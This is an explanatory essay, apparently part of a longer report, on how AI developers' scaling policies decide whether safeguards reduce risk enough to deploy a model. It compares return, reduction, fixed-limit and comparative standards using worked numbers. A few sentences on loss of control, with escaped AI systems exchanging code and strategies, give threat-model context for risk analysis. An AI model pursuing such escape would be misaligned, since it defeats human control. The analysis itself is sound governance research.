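# How far safeguards must reduce risk before an AI model may be deployed

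## How a conditional scaling policy decides whether a model may be deployed

A conditional scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer promises stronger protections as its models reach defined levels of dangerous ability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and writers on the subject often call all of them "frontier safety frameworks". These policies cover very large-scale harms, such as a biological attack, that a model might help someone carry out or might cause by acting on its own. Wrong answers and offensive text mostly fall under other company rules.

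A conditional scaling policy commits a developer to putting certain safeguards in place before deploying a model that can do a certain dangerous thing. Safeguards include filters on the model's answers, monitoring of users, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deployment usually means release to customers or the public, though OpenAI and Anthropic also apply parts of their policies to models that only their own staff use.

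### Where the policies came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed conditional scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic grouped the protections it would need into "AI Safety Levels" and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not meet the next level in time. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping risks "below acceptable levels".

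Other developers followed after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The most recent count, in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), is also twelve, but Zhu studied the developers that published after Seoul and did not search for newcomers.

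Counting all twelve policies as conditional is generous. METR found capability thresholds, the defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, in only nine of them. The policies from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Nine policies contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

The policies began as voluntary promises but now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework. Five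 of the largest developers published or updated fuller documents as the legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

### One threat, from threat model to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the whole sequence from threat to decision, and its treatment of biological weapons shows each step.

OpenAI begins by deciding which threats to track. A threat qualifies if the model could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure the relevant ability, and if the harm would be immediate or irreversible. The threat must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. For each threat that qualifies, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. The main one for biology concerns terrorists without state backing who make a weapon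 from a known agent. OpenAI fears that such attacks would become more likely and more frequent.

OpenAI then turns the threat into a capability threshold, which it calls High. A model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only so far as it exceeds what the same person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The threshold is therefore a measure of uplift, the increase in someone's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, gives examples. A model that gathers public information for an expert to interpret is below the threshold, but one that can troubleshoot a non-specialist's work about as well as a human expert would is above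 it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent or can carry out the full process of making a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

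OpenAI then tests how much the model knows about five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. To find out what the model could do for a determined attacker, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software they have. They compare its scores with cutoffs they set in advance. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. This group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

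These tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A model that fails questions on laboratory technique probably cannot guide a novice through the laboratory. A model that answers them well might still be of little use to a real novice with real equipment, and no one can run the full experiment to find out. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI says it has therefore treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It did so in August 2026 for the cyber abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic has had similar difficulty with a threshold for automated AI research. In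 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confident judgments of this kind were becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026).

If the committee finds that a new model has reached High in biology, or cannot rule this out, staff work out how the planned release could lead to harm. They choose safeguards against each path to harm, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. OpenAI describes three arguments that staff might make about a malicious user. The model may refuse to help, even when faced with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Monitoring may catch the user before the harm grows too large. Or OpenAI may restrict access to people it has reason to trust. Someone who stole the model's weights could bypass all of these safeguards,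 so a High model also needs strong security for its weights.

In practice, developers combine such measures. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for the same kind of threat described four layers: access rules, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers as they pass), a slower analysis of finished conversations, and a procedure for spotting new jailbreaks and patching them quickly. Each layer was meant to catch what the previous one missed.

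In the last step, staff write a Safeguards Report covering the routes to harm, the evidence on each safeguard, the remaining risk and any known weaknesses in the analysis. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, under the oversight of a board committee.

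Anthropic has tied the decision less closely to the threshold since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The policy still has a threshold for biological weapons, with safeguards attached.

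### Inherent risk, residual risk and what a threshold measures

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in ordinary speech. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The broader management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because the objective in that field is to protect human life.

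Developers have defined severity fairly precisely. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its document for regulators uses a much lower threshold, which includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither threshold includes a probability of harm above which OpenAI must hold a model back.

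Risk managers also distinguish inherent risk, which a system would pose without safeguards, from residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. In the biological example, the inherent risk is the risk from releasing a model that would answer any novice's questions about making a weapon. The residual risk comes from people who get past the filters and monitoring, or who steal the weights. Capability thresholds concern inherent risk. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by METR, defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The developer considers residual risk at the end of the process, when deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic describes residual risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations".

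A capability threshold therefore differs from a risk threshold, which would limit the probability of a harm of given severity. Testers can examine a model's capabilities in a laboratory, but risk also depends on how many people want to cause the harm, how hard the materials are to get, and how well the police and the health system respond. The distinction is not always sharp. Google DeepMind words one of its thresholds partly in terms of added "expected harm", and the EU Code of Practice requires developers to define their risk tiers by capability but lets them use risk estimates as well. Still, most of the thresholds that METR collected describe capabilities.

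Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that ten people a year would try to use a model for a biological attack, and that its unrestricted help would give each of them a 1 in 100 chance of success. The inherent risk is then 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade. Filters that stop 99 of every 100 such people for good reduce it to 0.001 a year, or one attack in a thousand years. Now suppose that a thousand people would try. The same model with the same filters leaves a residual risk of 0.1 attacks a year, which is as much as the unprotected model posed in the first case. The expected number of attacks is

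N × p × (1 − e)

where N is the number of people who try, p is the chance of success that the model gives each of them, and e is the share whom the safeguards stop. Capability tests are evidence about p, and safeguard tests are evidence about e. No test of the model reveals N.

The gap matters because a policy can require only a certain e. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed all twelve policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, say the core of a good policy is a link between an indicator of danger, such as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge, and an indicator of control, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that a filter blocks. If the first reaches a set value, the second must reach a set value too. They argue that the developer should also model the route to harm and show that, with the control at its required level, residual risk stays below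 its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Without a stated tolerance, the developer's choice of safeguards determines by default how much risk is accepted, and outsiders have little to check that choice against. All twelve policies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

Residual risk can also change after the deployment decision, even if the model doesn't. A new jailbreak lowers e, and p rises if precursor materials become easier to buy. A developer could therefore keep meeting its safeguard requirement as written while the risk grew. OpenAI addresses part of this problem by promising to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. But that promise, like the original decision, depends on some idea of how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

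## Four standards that safeguards could be required to meet

A rule about the risk that remains after safeguards needs a baseline. That baseline could be the level of risk before the model crossed its capability threshold, the risk the same model would pose without safeguards, a numerical limit set in advance, or the risk from rivals' models. Each baseline gives a different standard, and a model can meet one while failing another.

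### A formula for residual risk

Take one kind of harm, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, and consider its probability per year. Let R0 be that probability before the model is available, and R1 the probability once the model is available with no safeguards. The difference, R1 − R0, is the marginal risk of the unguarded model. If safeguards remove a share s of that difference, the residual risk is

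R = R0 + (1 − s)(R1 − R0)

Risk modellers already divide risk this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from attackers who use no language models, then estimates how much the models add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes limits that would apply across companies, also separates baseline harm from the harm that AI adds.

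The formula extends the earlier one for expected attacks, N × p × (1 − e), which left out people who would succeed without the model's help. Suppose each of N people has a chance p0 of success without the model and p1 with it. Safeguards that stop a share e of them return their chance to p0, so the expected number of attacks is N × [p0 + (1 − e)(p1 − p0)]. For rare events, this number is nearly the same as the yearly probability of an attack, and s equals e. But s is lower than e if the people who get past the safeguards are more capable than those who don't. A filter could then stop 90% of would-be attackers and remove much less than 90% of the added risk.

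The return standard requires R to be no higher than R0 plus a small allowance, a. Some allowance is unavoidable because, without one, any model that adds any risk would need perfect safeguards (s = 1).

The reduction standard requires s to reach some minimum, such as 90%, regardless of the level of R. A rule could also require a cut of a fixed number of percentage points.

The fixed-limit standard requires R to be no higher than a stated level, T. Substituting the formula for R gives (1 − s)(R1 − R0) ≤ T − R0, and rearranging gives the share that the safeguards must remove:

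s ≥ (R1 − T) / (R1 − R0)

The comparative standard requires R to be no higher than C, the risk that a rival's model of similar ability would pose if it were the only such model available. A looser version lets a developer weaken its safeguards as long as the total risk from all developers' models barely changes.

If R0 is already above T, the required s is greater than 1, so no safeguards can meet a limit on total risk. A regulator can avoid this by limiting the added risk instead. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to do a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This has the same formula as the return standard, with a number in place of "about". The two differ in how the rule-maker picks the number.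 An allowance under the return standard has to be small compared with R0, or risk has not really returned, whereas a limit can be whatever amount of added risk the rule-maker is prepared to defend.

### One set of safeguards, different verdicts

In a hypothetical example, R0 is 0.1% a year, R1 is 1% and T is 0.2%. The limit then requires s to be at least (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1), or about 89%. Safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk leave a total risk of 0.19% a year, so the model passes.

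If the developer's next model is more capable and raises R1 to 5%, safeguards that remove the same 90% of the added risk would leave a total risk of 0.59%, almost three times the limit. To pass, they would have to remove about 98%, which reduces the share of the added risk that may get through from 11% to 2%.

The comparison of all four standards assumes that the return standard allows a risk 0.05 percentage points above R0, the reduction standard requires a 90% reduction in risk, and a rival's model leaves a risk of 0.6%. The table adds a model that is barely dangerous and has light safeguards, and a later model that is much more dangerous.

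| Model | R1 | s | R | Return (R ≤ 0.15%) | Reduction (s ≥ 90%) | Fixed limit (R ≤ 0.2%) | Comparative (R ≤ 0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely dangerous | 0.18% | 50% | 0.14% | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| First example | 1% | 90% | 0.19% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Its successor | 5% | 90% | 0.59% | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A later model | 8% | 90% | 0.89% | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

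The safest model in the table fails the reduction standard, while the other three, including the most dangerous, meet it. The standard permits a residual risk of R0 plus a tenth of the risk the model would add without safeguards, so the permitted risk rises as models become more capable. A developer could meet the standard with every release, without its safeguards ever getting worse, while the yearly risk rose from 0.19% to 0.89%.

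The reduction standard has a practical advantage in that a developer can check it by testing the safeguards alone. Checking the fixed limit also requires estimates of R0 and R1, and those are poor. If experts can say only that R1 lies between 0.5% and 5%, the required share in the example could be anywhere from 75% to 98%. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that developers use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. Under that plan, someone still has to use the limit to recalculate s each time the capability level rises.

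Older industries often combine a limit with a duty to reduce risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries require operators to reduce risks between two such limits until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty to reduce therefore applies only to risks already below a maximum, whereas a reduction standard used alone would set no maximum.

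### Which earlier level?

The return standard depends on R0, which has so far been a single number. But "the earlier level" could mean at least three things: the risk in a world without AI, the risk just before the model crossed its capability threshold, or the risk in a world that already contains rivals' models.

These baselines can differ widely. Suppose the risk without AI is 0.1%, weaker models had raised it to 0.16% by the time the threshold was crossed, and rivals' models have since raised it to 0.6%. With an allowance of 0.05 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.15%, 0.21% or 0.65%, depending on the baseline. The first example model, at 0.19%, exceeds the first ceiling but meets the other two. Its successor, at 0.59%, meets only the third. If the baseline includes rivals' models, the return standard is nearly the same as the comparative one.

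For some threats, the world without AI does not provide a useful baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, since without the AI there is nothing to lose control of. R0 is then zero, so all of the permitted risk has to come from the allowance.

Baselines can also be fixed or change over time. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, contrasts a static historical baseline with an assessment of what a model adds to existing risk. A static baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A changing baseline adapts to what other developers do, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep".

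If each release may add 0.05 percentage points to the risk that existed just before it, risk creep can take the total from 0.1% to 0.6% after ten releases, even though every release met the rule. If each release may instead raise the existing risk by a fifth, the total after ten releases is about the same, but after twenty it is 3.8%, compared with 1.1% under the constant allowance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. It accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be informative, but rejects the comparison as a condition for releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

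There is also a reasonable case for the moving baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model which only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. That is correct about what one release changes. But it also acknowledges that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a model will do later. Users can remove its protections through further training, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model can still be jailbroken.

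European transport regulation has a rule close to the return standard, known by its French initials, GAMAB. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a comparison with the least careful competitor would look strange in other industries. For example, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because another airline had killed more people. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed AI developers' policies and found them inconsistent in specifying whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

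Two developers do give dates, though for a different purpose. OpenAI's High threshold for biology counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

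These dates keep the thresholds from drifting, so a new model can still reach the High threshold even if last year's models were nearly as helpful. But the dates only determine when safeguards become necessary, not how much risk may remain afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum separates the two, with one threshold for abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards and another for whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to deploy. A developer could measure uplift against a 2021 baseline and still compare the safeguarded model with whatever its rivals are selling today.

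### A model whose use grows tenfold

Suppose the first example model goes on sale with a residual risk of 0.19%, and a year later it has ten times as many users. Its safeguards work as well as before. If the added risk grows in proportion to use, R1 − R0 rises from 0.9 points to 9, and the residual risk rises to 1% a year, the same risk the model would have posed at launch with no safeguards. To get back under the limit, the safeguards would have to remove about 99% of the added risk.

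The result under the reduction standard is unchanged, because s is still 90%. The model now fails the fixed limit and is even further from meeting the return standard. Under the comparative standard, the result depends on where the new users came from. If they left a rival with weaker safeguards, the total risk may have fallen.

Whether risk grows in proportion to use depends on the type of harm. Williams and colleagues expect accidents, such as harmful health advice, to increase with the number of people exposed, though most such accidents are outside the scope of conditional scaling policies. The risk of deliberate attacks depends less closely on use. A determined terrorist group may have signed up in the first week, in which case adding millions of ordinary customers would change the risk little. However, Williams and colleagues note that bad actors may not know which model would help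 them most, and may choose a well-known one. Growth would then bring in more of them.

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as its size. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours, so ten times as much flying permits ten times as many expected failures. A limit on AI risk per conversation would work the same way, and the model in the example would meet it with any number of users. A limit on total yearly risk would cap the total however much the model was used, but it would require the developer to reassess the model after release.

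Two proposals include this reassessment. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period, and concludes that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank regulation, scores a model by multiplying its effective training compute, its autonomy and its reach, and has a coordinating body recalculate the score whenever the reach changes. The score is meant for harm from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, but it would also reflect a tenfold growth in the use of any model that was still well behind the market leader. However, reach is measured relative to the most widely deployed model, so if every developer's user base grew tenfold, no score would change.

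### Several developers just under the limit

Suppose that twelve developers each release a model like the one in the first example. Each model adds 0.09 percentage points of residual risk, and each developer can truthfully report that its model alone would bring the yearly risk to 0.19%, under the limit of 0.2%. If the added risks are independent, the yearly risk with all twelve models is about 1.2%, higher than the risk from one such model with no safeguards.

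The limit could instead apply to total risk, with each developer counting its rivals' models as part of R0. The first developer to release would then use up nearly all of the allowed risk. The second would start from 0.19% and need safeguards that removed about 99% of its added risk, and a third might be unable to release anything. This rule would control the total, but it would reward whoever released first, and a careless early developer could prevent a careful later one from releasing. *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget" that limits the risk each component of an AI system contributes. Applying this idea across companies would require someone with the authority to assign each company's share, which no single developer has.

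However, independence is a strong assumption. If the same ten people a year want to commit an attack, having twelve models available doesn't raise their number to 120. Each person will probably use whichever model helps most, so the total risk may be close to the risk from the model with the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which one developer's weaker safeguards would add nothing to the risk of misuse from a rival's equally capable but poorly guarded model. Bad actors must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more useful together.

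For loss of control, adding up the risks from individual models is more accurate. Williams and colleagues observe that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the risk. They also note that several escaped systems might interact, for instance by exchanging code and strategies, which would raise the total risk above the sum.

Adding up risks also fails when the risks are large. A participant in a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one of them stopped. Each developer could therefore correctly say that it adds only about 3 percentage points to the risk the others have already created. Under a rule that lets a developer proceed whenever it adds little to the total, all three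 could proceed, even though together they make a catastrophe almost certain.

Under the return standard, the total risk depends on the chosen baseline. If every developer measures against a world without AI and counts everyone's models, the industry as a whole has to stay near 0.1%. If each developer measures against the world just before its own release, the allowances add up, as they did with successive releases. The reduction standard does not limit the total, because twelve developers can each remove 90% of the risk their own models would add and the remaining risk still adds up.

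### Why "sufficient" selects none of the four

Policies seldom use any of these formulas. One of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed promises "sufficient protective measures" so that development and deployment can continue "in a safe manner". OpenAI promises regulators that it will reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and that it will deploy a model that exceeds them only after taking further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

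Whether safeguards are "sufficient" depends on their purpose, and each of the four standards assumes a different one, so committees that all use the word correctly can reach opposite decisions about the same model. In the table, the successor model's safeguards remove 90% of the added risk and leave 0.59%. A committee that required a large proportional cut would approve the model, as would one that compared it with the rival at 0.6%. A committee with a limit of 0.2% would refuse, and so would one that wanted risk back near 0.1%.

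"Acceptable" is closer to the fixed limit because it describes a level of risk, but no one can calculate the s it requires without a value for T. "Minimize" sounds stricter than any limit because it literally means reducing risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the developer stop earlier, at a point the phrase doesn't specify. Stelling and colleagues gave the policy that promises "sufficient protective measures" a score of 10% for showing that its safeguards would keep risk below a tolerance. A developer can show that only after deciding what to compare the risk with.

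## Rules that require risk to return to its earlier level

Some developers have set a more definite standard than "sufficient" by naming a level that risk must return to before release. OpenAI adopted such a rule in December 2023 and dropped it sixteen months later. Meta has a similar rule today.

### OpenAI's "medium" ceiling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and gather resources on its own. OpenAI planned to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and once with them (the post-mitigation score). It listed both scores on a Scorecard.

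| Score | What the model does | What OpenAI could do with a model that had this score after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Deploy it |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Deploy it |
| High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training create a threat | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
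| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or does the full engineering work without humans | Neither |

OpenAI's rule was that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." If a model scored high in even one category before safeguards, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had brought the risk "back at most to 'medium' level". Restricting the model to trusted users could count as a safeguard. The security required for the weights depended on the model's score before safeguards, because a thief would get the model without its filters.

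To produce the two scores, testers would run the same evaluations on a version of the model without safeguards and a version with them. They could fine-tune the first version for the misuse in question, to see the worst case they knew how to create. A sample Scorecard rated a model medium for autonomy before safeguards and low after them, because the unprotected model could finish some freelance jobs with help and the protected one could finish none. The sample was a template, with "X%" in place of most results. OpenAI also called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

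In one example scenario, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. OpenAI stops its deployment, adds safeguards, and keeps testing the model with and without them until the protected version scores medium. It also seeks an outside audit before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

OpenAI's rule required risk to return to roughly its level just before a model crossed the High threshold. That level was higher than the risk in a world without AI, because a medium model already gave weapons experts meaningful help. A developer's models could move from low to the top of medium without any safeguards. But the ceiling did not rise with each release, because OpenAI had written the levels down in advance. In that respect the rule was also a fixed limit, stated in words instead of numbers.

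OpenAI's rule was hard to apply to safeguards. The levels describe what a model can do for a user, while a filter mostly changes how often a user gets that help. Suppose a model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon and answers the last one fully. It is less useful than a textbook to most of the people asking, but as useful as a model rated high to one of them. OpenAI did not explain how to combine these outcomes into a single score. Repeating the capability tests does not solve this problem, because a low score may show only that the model refuses the testers' questions, and a determined attacker might spend weeks looking for a jailbreak.

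OpenAI (2025) still described the rule as current in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit. The second version of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, does not contain the rule. OpenAI explained that it had removed the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no operational part in its work, and it called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". It gave reasons for dropping the two words and the test, but not for dropping the ceiling, which it could have kept by requiring residual risk to be "below High".

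The rule had probably never forced OpenAI to reduce a model's risk. In the same document, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but it expected that to change soon. If that forecast was right, OpenAI replaced the ceiling with a duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk shortly before the ceiling would have started to matter.

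### The promise made at Seoul

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* have a similar structure but let each company choose its own level. Companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They also promised to deploy a model only if they assessed that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could achieve this. The UK government has recorded no change to this wording since.

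The commitments allow companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, or the setting in which people use the model. This choice affects which standard a company has accepted. If its threshold is an estimate of risk, such as a yearly probability of an attack, then keeping residual risk below it is a fixed-limit standard. Most companies instead chose capabilities, which can't be compared directly with residual risk, because a filter can lower the risk from a model without changing what the model can do. The most natural reading of their promise is that the safeguarded model must pose less risk than an unprotected model right at the threshold would. This reading makes the promise a return standard, with the same baseline as OpenAI's old rule.

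No company has shown that it keeps the promise on either reading. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had demonstrated that it matched its thresholds and safeguards to keep residual risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for reasoning that connects its security levels to specific threats.

### Meta's "moderate" level and Microsoft's re-testing

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had three risk levels: moderate, high and critical. A high-risk model gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Meta (2025) would not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, the level for models that gave no significant uplift. Meta conceded in a footnote that evaluations could not yet provide definitive numerical measures of uplift, so senior staff would make the final assessment.

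Meta announced the version now in force, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. Meta now rates a model high if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one of the threat scenarios. It may deploy such a model only after adding safeguards and validating that they "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model". Meta considers a moderate model safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against these threats. The rule therefore compares a dangerous model with safeguards to a weaker model without them. Among the current texts discussed here, it is the clearest example of a rule that requires risk to return to its earlier level.

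Meta also changed the baseline it uses to decide which outcomes its policy covers. In 2025 the policy covered a catastrophic outcome if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. Those tools could be read to include competitors' models, in which case each new release by a competitor would have narrowed the policy. The 2026 version specifies a baseline "without access to general-purpose AI", so the baseline no longer changes when competitors release stronger models.

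The new framework is less consistent about further development. Its table of thresholds lets Meta keep developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, a condition that is much easier to check.

Meta has applied the rule to several models in 2026, starting with Muse Spark. Tests of that model without safeguards could not rule out high risk in the chemical and biological domain, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* described the residual risk as "acceptable". Tests without safeguards could not rule out high risk in that domain for Muse Spark Contemplating, a related model, either. Meta rated it "moderate or lower" after safeguards, relying on those it had already validated for Muse Spark. In July, Meta (2026) could not rule out high risk from Muse Spark 1.1 in cybersecurity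 either. It again concluded that layered safeguards had reduced the residual risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain, and released the model. Meta writes these reports for models it is releasing, so none ends in a refusal. They show that a developer can state its conclusion in the terms of a return standard, although a rating of "moderate or lower" does not show how close the model came to high risk.

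Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft, like Amazon, commits to re-evaluating models with their safeguards in place to judge whether those safeguards are adequate. They gave both companies 25% for proof that the safeguards meet the required level, the highest score any developer received. Such re-testing amounts to a return standard only if the policy also specifies which results permit release. It also has the weakness OpenAI identified in its own practice unless the testers attack the safeguards as hard as a real adversary would.

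### Anthropic's "significantly more likely"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, contains a recommendation of this kind for the whole industry. The recommendation covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic asks the developer of such a model to argue convincingly that neither individuals nor fairly small groups will become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its weights.

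Anthropic's recommendations are stricter at its higher thresholds. For models that could substitute for world-leading weapons specialists, the argument must hold for well-resourced groups. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it must hold for users backed by top-tier states, and the developer must also show that malicious employees would not be "significantly enabled" to cause catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations, because its competitors might not follow them, but it expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons.

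"More likely" is a comparison, so the test limits the increase in risk rather than its level. In the notation of the previous section, it requires R to be no higher than R0 + a, with the word "significantly" in place of the allowance a. It is therefore a return standard with an unstated margin. It is stricter than OpenAI's old rule in one respect, because Anthropic's test for known weapons covers any individual or small team, including experts, whereas OpenAI accepted a model at medium that gave weapons experts meaningfully better help.

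The rule's strictness in practice depends on the margin, and a reader could interpret "significantly" in relative or absolute terms. Suppose that a person who wants to cause a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, and that a safeguarded model raises that chance to 1 in 100,000. The increase seems significant in relative terms, because the chance is ten times higher, but not in absolute terms, because it has risen by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If a thousand people are trying, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one in a thousand years to one in a century.

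Because the test applies to each user separately, the recommendation sets no limit on the total number of attacks. It also leaves unclear whether the argument must hold for every user or only for the typical one. The few users who find a working jailbreak may become far more likely to succeed in an attack, even if the average chance of success hardly changes. Anthropic seems to intend a standard between the two, since it asks for evidence that the safeguards are hard to circumvent "reliably" and "sustainably", which allows for an occasional jailbreak.

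The baseline is also unstated. Because the test covers harm through the developer's own products or stolen weights, the most likely comparison is between a world with that developer's models and one without them. All of the developer's products would then count together, so it could not pass by making each release only slightly riskier than the last. But twelve developers could still each add an insignificant amount of risk, and the combined increase could be significant.

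### The argument for a return standard

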